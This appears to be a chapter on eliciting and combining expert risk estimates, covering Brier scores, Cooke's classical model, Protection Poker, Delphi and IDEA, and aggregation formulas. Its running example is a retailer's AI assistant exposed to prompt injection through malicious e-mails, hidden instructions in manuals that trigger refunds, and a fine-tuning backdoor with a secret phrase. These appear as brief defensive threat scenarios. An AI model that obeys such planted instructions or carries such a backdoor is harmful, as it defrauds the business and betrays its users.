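A rater's probability estimates can be checked with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the estimated probability and the outcome. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. An engineer who gives a 20% chance that an attack will succeed in next month's test scores 0.64 if it succeeds and 0.04 if it fails. Lower scores are better, and the average over many events matters more than any single score.

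The Brier score is "strictly proper", which means that a rater gets her best expected score only by stating what she really believes. If she believes the probability is p but states r, then:

expected Brier score = (r − p)² + p × (1 − p)

She controls only the first term, which is smallest when r equals p. Many simpler rules don't reward honest reporting in this way. If the retailer scored its engineers by the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome, an engineer who believed an attack had a 20% chance would expect a score of 0.32 for saying 20% and 0.20 for saying 0%. Because lower scores are better, the rule would reward her for calling the attack impossible.

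The average Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell likely threats from unlikely ones. Suppose 10 of 100 threats happen. A rater who gave all 100 a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.09. A second rater gave 50% to the ten that happened and 10% to the rest. She is badly calibrated, since all of her 50% threats happened and none of her 10% threats did, but her score is better, at 0.034. Her ratings are much more useful for deciding what to fix first. They are less useful for setting a budget, because they would understate the expected loss from the ten threats that happened by half.

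In *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment*, Cooke (2022) objects to judging experts by adding up their scores for single events. An expert who gives heads a 50% chance on each of 100 coin tosses gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times. Cooke's own method, described below, scores the set of answers as a whole.

### Asking for a range

Some ratings concern a quantity, such as the share of malicious e-mails that get a refund. People asked for a range usually make it too narrow. Haran reports in a dissertation that ranges people are 90% confident in typically contain the right answer about 50% of the time.

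Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010), in *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, tested a question with four parts:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you, as a percentage, that the true value lies in your range?

The usual three-part question fixes the confidence level in advance, for example at 80%, and the rater has to find a range to match. In the four-part question, she sets the range first and then judges how confident she is in it. The wording and order vary. In one version by Mandel and Collins, the questions for both bounds begin with "realistically", and the rater states her confidence before her best guess. IDEA, a procedure for groups, also uses the four-part question.

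Because raters choose different levels of confidence, the analyst rescales their ranges to a common level before comparing them. For 80%, the formulas are:

new lower bound = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × 80 ÷ confidence

new upper bound = best guess + (highest − best guess) × 80 ÷ confidence

Suppose an engineer's best guess is that a fraction 0.10 of a tester's malicious e-mails will get a refund, and she is 60% confident that the true fraction is between 0.05 and 0.30. Converting this to an 80% range multiplies both distances from her best guess by 80/60, which gives a range of about 0.033 to 0.367.

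If a rescaled bound falls below 0 or above 1, the analyst has to set it to 0 or 1. The formulas also assume that a range widens in proportion to confidence. If the engineer's uncertainty followed a bell curve on each side of her best guess, going from 60% to 80% confidence would widen the range by about half, giving roughly 0.024 to 0.405. Rescaling to a higher confidence level can therefore leave a range too narrow, especially if the rater's original confidence was low.

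Speirs-Bridge and colleagues ran three studies, with 21, 24 and 34 experts in public health or ecology, who predicted disease rates or populations of marine invertebrates. The experts' 80% confidence ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, an average overconfidence of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). Two of the studies suggest that the four-part question reduces overconfidence more than the three-part one, by 0.61 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18). The four-part question therefore probably helps, but by an uncertain amount, and the facilitator should still expect 80% ranges to miss the truth more than one time in five.

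Haran proposes dividing all the possible values into intervals and asking for the probability of each. For the malicious e-mails, the engineer would give one probability for 0–5%, another for 5–10%, and so on. Haran found that this reduced the bias and sometimes eliminated it. The method takes more effort per question, so it suits a few important estimates better than a list of thirty threats.

### Cooke's classical model

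To check its raters, a team needs questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know, but the raters don't. For example, in a study for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016 (the answer was 200).

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed the classical model in the 1980s to turn answers like these into weights for the experts. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, prefer the term "statistical accuracy" to "calibration", because engineers tend to take "calibration" to mean that somebody is adjusting the experts' answers.

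For each question, the rater gives three values. She thinks there is a 5% chance that the true answer is below the lowest, a 50% chance that it is below the middle one, and a 95% chance that it is below the highest. These values divide the possible answers into four bands, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers over many questions. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, measures the departure from those shares as follows:

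statistic = 2 × N × the sum, over the four bands, of s × ln(s ÷ p)

N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in a band, and p is the share expected there.

Suppose one of the retailer's engineers answers ten test questions, and the bands contain 2, 3, 3 and 2 of the true answers. Each outer band contributes 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.05) = 0.277, and each inner band contributes 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.45) = −0.122. The four contributions add up to 0.311, and multiplying by 20 gives a statistic of about 6.2.

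The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated rater would get a statistic at least that large by chance. The analyst looks it up in a table of the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here the score is about 0.10, which means that a perfectly calibrated rater would do at least this badly about one time in ten, not that there is a 10% chance that the engineer is well calibrated.

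The score falls quickly as more answers land outside the range. In an example from *2.3.4 Computing calibration scores*, part of a TU Delft course, the bands contain 1, 2, 5 and 2 answers and the score is 0.19. With 2, 3, 2 and 3 answers, it would be 0.014. Ten questions are few for such a test, since each outer band should contain only half an answer on average. Cooke says that ten questions can reveal only large differences between experts, but that such differences are common.

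A rater could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful. The model therefore has a second score, for information, which measures how far she concentrates her probability compared with spreading it evenly. The analyst first sets a range that covers everybody's answers and the true one, with a small margin. In the simplest version, the score for one question is:

information = the sum, over the four bands, of p × ln(p ÷ the band's share of the range)

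Suppose the range runs from 0 to 100 refunds. A rater who answers 20, 30 and 40 scores 1.16. A second rater, who answers 10, 30 and 50, has a 90% range twice as wide and scores 0.58.

A rater's weight is proportional to calibration × information, or zero if her calibration score is below a chosen cut-off. Here is how the weights might come out for three engineers, with no cut-off:

| Engineer | True answers in the four bands | Calibration | Average information | Product | Weight |
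|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 3, 2, 3 | 0.014 | 1.16 | 0.016 | 6% |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.059 | 21% |
| C | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.205 | 73% |

Engineer A gave the most precise answers but has the least influence, because half of the true answers fell outside her ranges. The method is designed to make calibration matter more than information. Calibration scores often vary by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while information scores typically vary by less than a factor of three. With a cut-off of 0.05, A would get no weight, B 22% and C 78%. In the full method, the analyst tries different cut-offs and keeps the one that gives the combined answer the highest product of calibration and information scores. This often leaves one or two experts with all the weight.

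The analyst then uses these weights to average the experts' probability distributions. Averaging their bounds is simpler but can produce a range that none of them thinks likely. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging the bounds a common and rather severe mistake.

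### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

Performance weights should look good on the questions used to set them. Testing them on other questions is fairer, but researchers rarely learn the answers to the questions a study was commissioned to settle. Colson and Cooke therefore split the test questions. They used 80% to set the weights and the remaining 20% to compare the result with equal weights, and repeated this for every possible split.

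They did this for 33 studies conducted between 2006 and 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to childhood obesity. Performance weights had the higher average product of calibration and information in 26. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in a thousand times. Cooke and colleagues later extended the set to 49 studies, and performance weights scored higher in 42. The larger set includes the original 33, so it isn't independent confirmation.

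Performance weighting had the advantage in the 49 studies because it gave considerably narrower ranges. Its average calibration score on the held-back questions was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A team that cares most about avoiding ranges that miss the true value might reasonably prefer equal weights.

Earlier tests gave mixed results. Robert Clemen removed one question at a time from 14 studies and predicted its answer using weights based on the remaining questions. Performance weights did better in nine studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. If the analyst removes a question that a rater answered badly, that rater's weight rises,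 and the method relies on the rater more when predicting the answer to that question. Colson and Cooke also found large differences between some of Lin and Cheng's figures and those from the standard software.

Another objection is that these comparisons use the same product of scores that the model was built to reward. Justin Eggstaff and colleagues also checked which method's middle estimate was closer to the truth, and performance-weighted estimates were closer in 74% of 75 million comparisons. All of these comparisons come from re-splitting the questions in about 60 studies, so they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

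Critics have also suggested that differences between experts are mostly noise, since anyone can be tired or get unlucky questions. To test this, Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were noise, the real panel's average calibration score would be above the middle of the shuffled results in 24 or 25 of the 49 studies. It was above the middle in 42. The researchers estimate that noise alone could account for the differences in about a fifth of the panels, so in most panels some experts really were better than others at answering this kind of question.

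Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding. Cooke and colleagues report that agreeing on the test questions often takes longer than writing them, and that the hardest part is finding an analyst who understands the statistics.

The retailer could get much of the benefit without weighting experts by performance. When Cooke and colleagues averaged the experts' middle estimates, the typical error was 1.65 times as large as with performance-weighted distributions and 1.46 times as large as with equally weighted ones. Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining the full distributions. The 1.65 figure also overstates the advantage of performance weights, because the researchers used the same questions to set the weights and to measure the errors.

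### Calibration among security professionals

Ryan, Mazzuchi and colleagues applied this approach to security in *Quantifying information security risks using expert judgment elicitation* (2012). Two security specialists and two specialists in expert judgement wrote the questions and tried them on a small group. Security experts then answered both test questions and questions about the risks of interest in structured interviews. The researchers used the results to build starting distributions for models of cyber attacks. The study is good evidence that the approach is practical in security, but weaker evidence that the estimates were accurate.

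Teams without test questions often look for other signs of a good rater. Holm, Ekstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Indicators of expert judgement and their significance*, examined three such signs in four cyber security surveys with a total of 271 participants. Agreement with the other experts had an average correlation of 0.407 with calibration, while experience and self-rated expertise had no significant correlation with it.

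A correlation of 0.407 means that agreement accounts for about 17% of the variation in calibration. A rater who often disagrees with the others is somewhat more likely to be badly calibrated, but a facilitator who dropped her for that reason could lose the only person who understands a new attack. The results also give the facilitator little reason to defer to the most senior or most confident rater.

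*An Analysis Of Judgment Variability Amongst Cybersecurity Participants*, a master's thesis by Chenette, compared forecasts by security professionals with those of other IT staff in 20 surveys. The results did not support the claim that the two groups' forecasts differed. They do not show how accurate either group was, and a real difference may have been too small to detect. Still, a job title in security seems to be a poor substitute for testing how well someone forecasts.

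### Can training help?

Training can quickly reduce overconfidence. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) reports that overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials fell significantly after two minutes of training. According to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025), the training consisted of showing the officials data on patterns of overconfidence.

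A warning about overconfidence is easy to include in any session, but it may just make people less certain about everything. An engineer who lowers all her probabilities by the same proportion will be less overconfident, but she will still rank the threats in the same order.

Longer courses use repeated practice with feedback. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment* (Goldenson and Stoddard, 2013) describes sessions of two and a half to three hours with 36 people, mostly graduate students with industry experience. They gave ranges they were 90% confident contained the right answer, saw the answers after each set of questions, and discussed how to do better. Some answered general questions, such as the height of the Hoover Dam, some answered questions about real software projects, and some did both.

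| | General knowledge | Software projects |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the sets | 14 | 29 |
| Questions | Four sets of 20 | Three sets of 10 |
| Median share of ranges containing the answer, first set | 40% | 10% |
| Median share, last set | 80% | 70% |

Training doesn't account for all of the improvement on software questions. From the second set onwards, participants also got more facts about each project and a table of similar projects, which made the answers easier to estimate. Their typical error fell from 88% of the true value to 19%, and practice in stating confidence is unlikely to have caused such a large drop alone. No group received the extra information without the training, so we can't separate the two effects.

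The results suggest an easy way for the retailer to improve its ratings. Before asking the raters how many malicious e-mails will succeed, the facilitator could show them results from earlier versions of the assistant. This might help at least as much as another hour of practice.

In the first group, seven people had trained on general questions the day before. Their ranges for the software questions contained the right answer more often than the ranges of people who hadn't trained. Seven people are too few to show that skill at general questions carries over to professional judgements.

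### Test questions for machine-learning threats

Test questions should resemble the judgements the team needs, and raters should not be able to look up or remember the answers. The questions should also be fairly independent. If all ten concern prompt injection on the same model, an engineer who overestimates that model may get them all wrong, and her calibration score would then count one mistake ten times.

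Red-team results are the most convenient source for the retailer. A red team is a group that attacks a system with the owner's permission. Before the session, a tester could send the assistant 200 malicious e-mails, then withhold the results while the raters estimate how many led to a refund. She could ask similar questions about manuals with hidden instructions or the fraud classifier. The answers depend on her skill and wording, so she should describe both to the raters. They also apply to one version of the assistant, and the next fine-tuning may change them.

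**Incident counts** reflect what real attackers do. *Experiences from using indicators to validate expert judgments in security risk analysis* describes an analysis that used indicators based on historical data to check experts' likelihood estimates. The retailer could ask a rater how many refunds its staff identified as fraudulent in a past quarter. The question has to specify "identified" because some fraud goes unnoticed. Otherwise, a rater who correctly estimated total fraud would score worse than one who guessed how much the staff had caught.

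**Benchmark results** come from standard sets of tasks that researchers run on many models. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) used them as questions with known answers to check estimates from panels of language models. The retailer could check its human raters the same way, for instance by asking them what share of the attacks in a published collection will succeed against a model that nobody has tested yet. But this tests only some of the judgement raters need. In the method described in *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, experts also have to estimate from benchmark results how much AI would help a real attacker, and there are no known answers to check those estimates against.

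### Why the skill may not carry over to rare events

The threats that worry the retailer most, such as a working backdoor or a leak of the whole ticket archive, may never happen. A rater can do well on all the test questions above and still be badly wrong about these threats.

Calibration questions test a different skill from rating a new kind of attack. An engineer who estimates how many of 200 e-mails succeed can draw on similar tests she has seen, but she has little to compare with the first attack of its kind. Cooke's bands also check only whether the true answers fall outside her 90% ranges about as often as they should, so they can't show whether she can tell a chance of one in a hundred from one in a thousand.

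Red-team results also don't show whether anyone will try the attack. A real attacker would have to decide that spending months planting tickets is worth the trouble. That decision depends on how much money is at stake and which easier frauds are available, and it may change when the retailer improves its defences.

The evidence for the classical model is also inconclusive. Cross-validation studies show that a rater's performance on some test questions helps to predict their performance on others, but the studies can't show that it helps to predict performance on the questions of real interest, because the answers to those are usually unavailable.

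Calibrating a rater against real outcomes takes too long. Suppose an engineer gives 30 independent threats a 4% chance each for the coming year. If she is right, there is still a 29% chance that none of them will happen. If the true chance is only 1% each, that probability rises to 74%. A year without incidents therefore barely distinguishes an accurate rating from one that is four times too high. The Brier score doesn't help much, because saying 4% when the truth is 1% raises the expected score for each threat by only 0.0009.

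The retailer can reduce the problem by dividing a rare threat into parts and testing those it can. For the backdoor, a tester could plant tickets in a copy of the archive, fine-tune a copy of the model and count how many tickets it takes to make the secret phrase work. The raters could estimate that number beforehand, so it would also serve as a test question. They would still have to judge whether anyone will try the attack, and the facilitator should record that estimate separately so that readers don't mistake it for a test result.

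## How is disagreement between raters resolved?

Suppose three of the retailer's engineers estimate the chance that hidden text in a manufacturer's manual will cause a serious refund fraud in the next year. They answer 2%, 10% and 50%. If the facilitator only averages the answers, she won't learn why they differ, and some possible reasons would make an average inappropriate.

### Finding the cause

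Raters can disagree about at least five things, and each has its own remedy:

| What they disagree about | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The question | One engineer counts any wrongful refund as serious, another only a large loss | Rewrite the question and rate again |
| The system | One believes the refund service checks the order record | Read the code or ask the engineer who runs it |
| The attacker | One pictures a dishonest employee at a manufacturer, another an organised gang | Name the attacker, or rate each one separately |
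| The forecast | They share the facts but differ on whether anyone will try | Exchange reasons, estimate again, then combine the estimates |
| The harm | One cares as much about refusing an honest customer as about paying a fraudster | Ask whoever is responsible for the business to set the priority |

Averaging the ratings is suitable only for the fourth kind of disagreement. If the refund service does check the order record, the engineer who assumed it doesn't is wrong, and giving his estimate a third of the weight makes the result worse.

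Raters' written reasons usually show why they disagree, especially if each rater also names the attacker they had in mind. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict events on the Great Barrier Reef. One question asked for the average number of crown-of-thorns starfish that observers would count in a two-minute tow behind a boat. One participant answered 60, apparently confusing the count with the percentage of coral cover, and later changed it to 0.6. Another had the wrong location for the reef and lowered their estimate to 4 after correcting the mistake. The actual average was 0.14, so the second participant's revised estimate was still far too high.

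*Practical challenges of requirements prioritization based on risk estimation* (Herrmann and Paech, 2009) reports similar trouble with ambiguous units. Students had to give probabilities as percentages, which led to a discussion about what the percentages meant. For some threats a percentage seemed to mean a share of users, and for others a share of the time. To explain why their results differed so much, several students mentioned different goals, different experience and uncertainty. Individual students also blamed missing information, misunderstandings of the method and time pressure.

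### Open discussion until everyone agrees

The simplest procedure is to let the group talk until it settles on one rating. People can correct each other's mistakes, but the final rating doesn't show who still has doubts.

Herrmann and Paech's two experiments allow a rough comparison between individual and group ratings. In the first, ten master's students worked individually on an invented online flea market. They put nine proposed improvements, such as encrypting customer data and adding a backup server, in order of priority, once by simple ranking and once by estimating how much each would reduce the probability and damage of various mishaps. In the second, 24 students in seven moderated groups did the same for seven improvements to a software tool used in their course. Each group discussed every value until it agreed.

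The priorities varied less in the second experiment. Their standard deviation, divided by the average priority, was 25% lower for simple ranking and 17% lower for risk estimation. Discussion may have helped, but Herrmann and Paech also changed several other things. The students knew the system, the criteria were clearer, and the groups estimated damage in hours lost instead of percentages. A spreadsheet also showed them how each estimate affected the priorities.

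The published rankings suggest that the improvement was smaller than it looks. The average correlation between two students' rankings is about 0.17 for simple ranking and 0.12 for risk estimation. Between two groups' rankings, it is 0.41 and 0.26. But most groups put the same proposal last, which was to limit how many students could use the tool at once. Without that proposal, the correlations between groups fall to 0.06 and −0.01, so the groups agreed on almost nothing else. Because each group had agreed on its own ranking, a company that holds a single session would see only that agreement.

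The groups also took 3.4 times as long per estimate as the individuals did for simple ranking, and 2.3 times as long for risk estimation. Counting every member's time, the total effort was about eight to twelve times as great. The participants still named 20 advantages of group discussion and only six disadvantages. Nobody could check whose priorities were right, so the experiments don't show whether the extra time produced better ratings.

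### Protection Poker

Protection Poker gives the discussion a fixed structure. Williams, Gegick and Meneely, in *Protection Poker*, adapted it from Planning Poker, a card game in which programmers estimate how much work a new feature will take. The team rates the features it is about to build, rather than a list of threats:

risk = total value of the assets an attacker could exploit × exposure

Exposure means how easy the feature makes it to attack the system. In the version described in SINTEF's *Protection Poker*, from a Norwegian research organisation, the cards run from "<10" through 20, 30 and so on to 100. A session goes as follows:

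1. The team agrees on what the lowest and highest cards mean for this product.
2. Someone explains the feature, and the team discusses who might attack it and which assets it affects.
3. After a brief discussion of an asset's value, everyone picks a card in secret, and they all show their cards at once.
4. The people with the highest and lowest cards explain their choices, and the others join in.
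5. Everyone votes again. This continues until they agree or the moderator decides that more talk is useless and suggests a value.
6. The team votes on exposure in the same way, calculates the risk and compares it with the risk of other features.

Suppose the retailer wants its assistant to keep notes on customers between e-mails. The team values the customers' details at 90 and the refund money at 60. The first votes on exposure are 20, 30, 40 and 90. The engineer who voted 90 explains that a fraudster could get an instruction into the notes and use it weeks later. The one who voted 20 had assumed that only staff could write notes. After a second vote the team settles on 70, which gives a risk of (90 + 60) × 70 = 10,500. This number is useful only for comparing the feature with the retailer's other features, since a 100 means something different for each product.

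Showing the cards at the same time keeps people from copying the first vote they see, but the votes still aren't fully independent because the team has already discussed the asset or feature.

Williams and colleagues consider disagreement useful because it often points to a hidden security problem. They tried the game with about 50 undergraduates, who looked for flaws in a health-records application and then rated them. The groups often disagreed, and the arguments led students to look for more flaws. Teaching assistants thought the students learned more than those in earlier terms, but there was no control group. Williams's university, NC State, also reported that a trial at the software company Red Hat had found vulnerabilities before they got into its products.

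In *Collaborative Security Risk Estimation in Agile Software Development*, Tøndel, Jaatun and colleagues (2019) studied the game more closely. Six teams of fourth-year students used it in three-month projects for outside customers, 16 teams of graduate students used it on a health-records system, and professionals tried it in single sessions. In sessions of 50 to 70 minutes, the project teams valued two or three assets and rated at most three features. They usually agreed after two votes, though some assets took much longer than others, up to 17 minutes.

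That record of agreement should be read with some caution, because the researchers who ran the sessions proposed compromise values to speed things up. Three of the six project teams had dominant or passive members, which spoiled the mood. Some students said that forceful players had too much influence and that trying to reach consensus could end in fighting. Important points also got lost because nobody wrote them down.

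The students also noticed a flaw in the formula. If one team lists "customer details" as a single asset worth 90, and another lists names, addresses and order histories at 50 each, the second team gets a total of 150 for the same data. Tøndel and colleagues therefore recommend identifying the assets before the session.

Of the 46 graduate students who answered the questionnaire, 37 agreed that the game improved security, as did 16 of 21 professionals. But the project teams mostly saw no such effect on their finished products, perhaps because four of the six projects had little worth attacking. Only one project team played again without the researchers, and only once. Tøndel and colleagues conclude that consensus is unrealistic in many settings and that teams need not treat it as a strict goal. Their study is good evidence of what people think of the game and where they struggle with it, but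 it didn't test whether the final ratings were accurate.

### Delphi and IDEA

The Delphi method avoids open argument. Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, developed it in the late 1940s. Williams and colleagues describe the original form, in which participants forecast separately and anonymously. An organiser tabulates the answers and sends them back, and everyone forecasts again, knowing what the others predicted but not why.

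Anonymity makes it easier for a junior engineer to contradict her manager. But suppose she answered 50%, and her two colleagues answered 2% and 10% because they know that the refund service checks orders. She can't learn about the check from their numbers alone. She may drop to 20% just because she is outnumbered, so the narrower range that Delphi typically produces is weak evidence that anyone has learned something. Barry Boehm, a software engineer, added a discussion between rounds and called the result Wideband Delphi. Planning Poker and Protection Poker are versions of it.

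IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") also includes a discussion but doesn't require agreement. Each participant first studies the question alone and gives a private estimate, often using the four-part question. The facilitator then shows the group everyone's estimates and comments without real names. The participants clarify what the question means, compare evidence and look for reasons they might be wrong. Each then gives a second private estimate, and an analyst combines the second estimates with a formula. *Horizon Scan of Emerging Issues at the Intersection of National Security* describes a panel of 33 people who used IDEA to score emerging issues involving AI and the military. The organisers kept scores anonymous in both rounds to protect individual judgements from group pressure.

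For the retailer, the second round might end with estimates of 5%, 10% and 30%. The engineer who estimated 30% would not have to agree with the others, and the facilitator would have a record of how much each person had changed their estimate and why.

The reef study tested this procedure by e-mail, with eight groups and 13 questions whose answers later became known. Of the 58 people who completed both rounds, 44 changed at least one best guess, and 36 of those 44 became more accurate overall. When a typical participant changed a best guess, it improved about two times in three. The groups' combined guesses gained less accuracy, and improved in only about half of the cases where they changed. The typical group's 80% ranges also improved slightly, containing the truth 77% of the time after discussion, compared with 69% before.

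Hemming and colleagues had no control group that simply answered twice, so second thoughts could explain part of the gain. They also didn't compare IDEA with having a group discuss until it reached consensus. They did find that groups of five to nine people did about as well as the average of all 58, so the retailer would probably gain little from inviting dozens of raters.

### Anchoring, dominance and polarisation

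Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a number already seen, including one's own first estimate. The typical participant in the reef study changed only three of 13 best guesses. Some also seemed to extend the background data in a straight line, which would work poorly if conditions changed sharply. Hemming and colleagues therefore recommend holding such data back until after the first estimates. The retailer could do this by showing raters its earlier test results between the two rounds. Raters would still benefit from the data, and the facilitator could see how much it changed their estimates.

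In Herrmann and Paech's first experiment, data strongly affected the students' estimates but did not bring them closer together. A week after the main session, the students received published statistics on security incidents and again estimated the probability of two attacks. Their average estimate rose from 15% to 33% for one attack and from about 8% to 45% for the other. The standard deviation stayed at about 22 percentage points for the first attack and rose from 17 to 20 for the second. The spread fell by more than half relative to the average, but only because the averages rose so much. Several students also doubted that the statistics, which came from a survey of other organisations, applied to an online flea market.

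In the second experiment, the student who served as project manager organised the consensus in almost every group, and participants listed this dominance among the disadvantages. Listening to the project managers may have been reasonable, since they had used the software for longer than the others. But in the reef study, as in the cyber security surveys by Holm and colleagues, neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise usefully predicted who would do well. Williams and colleagues warn that a session has failed if people simply accept the estimate of the most respected person present.

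Group polarisation is the tendency of a discussion to push a group further in the direction its members already leaned. Four engineers who privately rate a threat 60, 70, 70 and 80 might persuade each other that it deserves a 90. Neither the studies of Protection Poker nor Herrmann and Paech's experiments measured this effect. Hemming and colleagues saw little sign of social pressure, but their participants, unlike people in a meeting, exchanged comments by e-mail and never had to agree. The retailer's facilitator could watch for polarisation by comparing the average first vote with the final value. If the final values are regularly more extreme and nobody has offered new facts, she should use the first votes instead.

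### Combining the estimates with a formula

Suppose the three engineers have exchanged their reasons, agree on the facts and still answer 0.02, 0.10 and 0.50. The mean is their sum divided by three, and the median is the middle answer. A third method uses odds:

odds = probability ÷ (1 − probability)

The engineers' odds are 0.0204, 0.111 and 1. Their geometric mean is the cube root of their product, about 0.131. To turn this back into a probability, the analyst divides it by one plus itself, which gives 0.116. If the fraud would cost $50,000, the three methods lead to different expected losses:

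| Method | Annual probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.207 | $10,300 |
| Median | 0.10 | $5,000 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.116 | $5,800 |

A fix that prevents the fraud and costs $7,000 a year is worth buying according to the mean but not the other two formulas. The choice of formula can therefore determine what the retailer does, even with the same information about the threat.

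Each formula has a weakness. The highest answer strongly influences the mean. The median ignores how far away the other answers are, so it would still be 0.10 if the third engineer had said 0.99. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to very small answers. If the first engineer had said 0.0002 instead of 0.02, the result would fall from 0.116 to 0.027, while the mean would hardly change. An answer of zero would make the result zero whatever the others said. This sensitivity is a serious drawback for rare threats, because few people can tell one chance in fifty from one in five thousand.

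The mean is the right choice if exactly one engineer has the correct view and each is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three are estimating the same number and tend to err by similar factors in both directions.

Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, compared such formulas on three sets of forecasts. The first set was about whether published social science findings would replicate, and the other two were about political, economic and military events. The differences between methods were small. Their average Brier scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.15 on the first set and differed by no more than 0.02 on the other two. The mean and the median were often among the worst methods, while averaging the log odds (equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds) mostly ranked in the middle.

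The method that did best on most measures moves the mean further from 0.5. The reasoning is that each forecaster knows only part of the evidence, so their average is too cautious. But the retailer should not use this method without its own data. With the setting that Hanea and colleagues used for the social-science findings, the engineers' mean of 0.207 would become about 0.008, which is lower than any of the three estimates. About half of those findings had held up, while most threats on a retailer's list never happen in a given year, and nobody knows whether the same adjustment would suit such threats.

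With the performance weights of 6%, 21% and 73% from the earlier example of three engineers, the combined probability would be 0.39 if the best performer had said 0.50, and 0.066 if they had said 0.02. The expected loss would be about $19,400 in the first case and $3,300 in the second, so the retailer would need to be confident in the weights. Hanea and colleagues note that judging people on the probabilities of events takes far more test questions than judging them on quantities. They also tried substitutes for past performance. Giving more weight to people who gave narrower ranges worked reasonably well, but they could not say whether collecting extra information, such as quiz scores, was worth the effort.

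Averaging the raters' whole distributions, as in Cooke's classical model, produces a mixture distribution, which keeps their views separate until later in the calculation. For a single event in a single year, this gives the same answer as the mean, but over a longer period the answers differ. If the yearly chance stays the same, the three engineers' views imply a 10%, 41% and 97% chance of at least one fraud within five years, which average 49%. An analyst who averaged first and then used 0.207 for every year would get 69%. If one of the engineers is right, 49% is the correct figure, because that engineer may be the one who said 2%, in which case five years without fraud are quite likely.

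The order of averaging also matters when raters estimate both probability and damage. Suppose one engineer expects a 50% chance of losing $10,000 and another a 2% chance of losing $400,000. Their expected losses are $5,000 and $8,000, which average $6,500. If the analyst averages the probabilities and the damages separately and then multiplies, the result is $53,300. Herrmann and Paech noticed a milder case in their second experiment, where one description covered both a frequent minor mishap and a rare serious one. They advise averaging the raters' risks instead. In such cases the raters are probably thinking of different events, so splitting the threat in two would be better still.

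### What organisations can do besides

Some disagreements don't need resolving because they don't affect the decision. For a loss of $50,000, the engineers' estimates of the expected loss range from $1,000 to $25,000. All three should want a fix that costs $500 a year, and none should want one that costs $30,000. The retailer needs to resolve the disagreement only when the cost of the fix falls between their lowest and highest estimates.

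A cautious team might **take the highest rating**, which here would mean planning for a 50% chance. This protects against ignoring the only rater who has noticed a problem. Hanea and colleagues offer some indirect support by suggesting that people who keep an unusual estimate after discussion may have good reasons. But the rule overstates risk more as the number of raters grows. If each of five raters independently rates one in ten minor threats as "high", the team will overrate 41% of its minor threats. None of the studies above tested the rule.

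Another option is to **let the risk owner decide**. This is the person who answers for the loss and has the authority to accept it, such as the retailer's product owner or, for a larger sum, its head of operations. This option suits disagreements about how much a harm matters, because more evidence can't settle those. Tøndel and colleagues cite a 2017 survey of security practice, mostly at big companies, in which 30% required formal sign-off to accept risks. The practice is fairly common, but the figure doesn't show whether it leads to better decisions. They also cite a review that describes product owners as overworked, hard to reach and lacking knowledge of requirements such as security. The retailer should probably have a rule for when a disagreement goes to someone more senior, for example when the highest estimate implies a loss above $20,000.

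Teams can also **record the dissent**. For the manuals, the entry might read: "Rated 10%. One engineer says 50%, because staff load manuals without checking them. Rate again if anyone finds hidden text in a manual." Tøndel and colleagues saw teams lose the reasons behind their scores, along with open questions, possible attacks and ideas for tests, so they recommend writing these down. They didn't test whether better notes led to better decisions. IDEA produces much of this record automatically, since it keeps everyone's final estimate.

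**Testing** is the best way to settle a disagreement about how the system behaves. Suppose the engineer who said 50% expects one in five manuals with hidden instructions to trigger a refund, while the engineer who said 2% expects one in a hundred. A tester could load 20 such manuals into a copy of the assistant. If the attempts are independent and none works, that result is about 70 times as likely if the second engineer is right as if the first is. The engineers might still disagree about whether anyone at a manufacturer will try the attack.

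### Reporting the spread

A reader given only the figure of $10,300 cannot tell that one engineer expects a loss of $1,000 and another $25,000. Hemming and colleagues argue that estimates reported without any uncertainty can mislead the people who rely on them. They also criticise the policies of the International Union for Conservation of Nature and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change for asking expert groups to reach consensus with little advice on how to do so.

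The risk owner can also use the spread of estimates, but not the average alone, to decide whether to investigate further. Suppose the fix costs $7,000 and she thinks each engineer is equally likely to be right. Without further evidence, she should buy the fix, because the mean expected loss is $10,300. If she could learn who was right, she would buy it only if the 50% estimate was correct, and would otherwise accept an expected loss of $1,000 or $5,000. This would reduce her average cost from $7,000 to about $4,300, so she could justify paying up to about $2,700 for an investigation that settled the question, and less for one that only narrowed it down.

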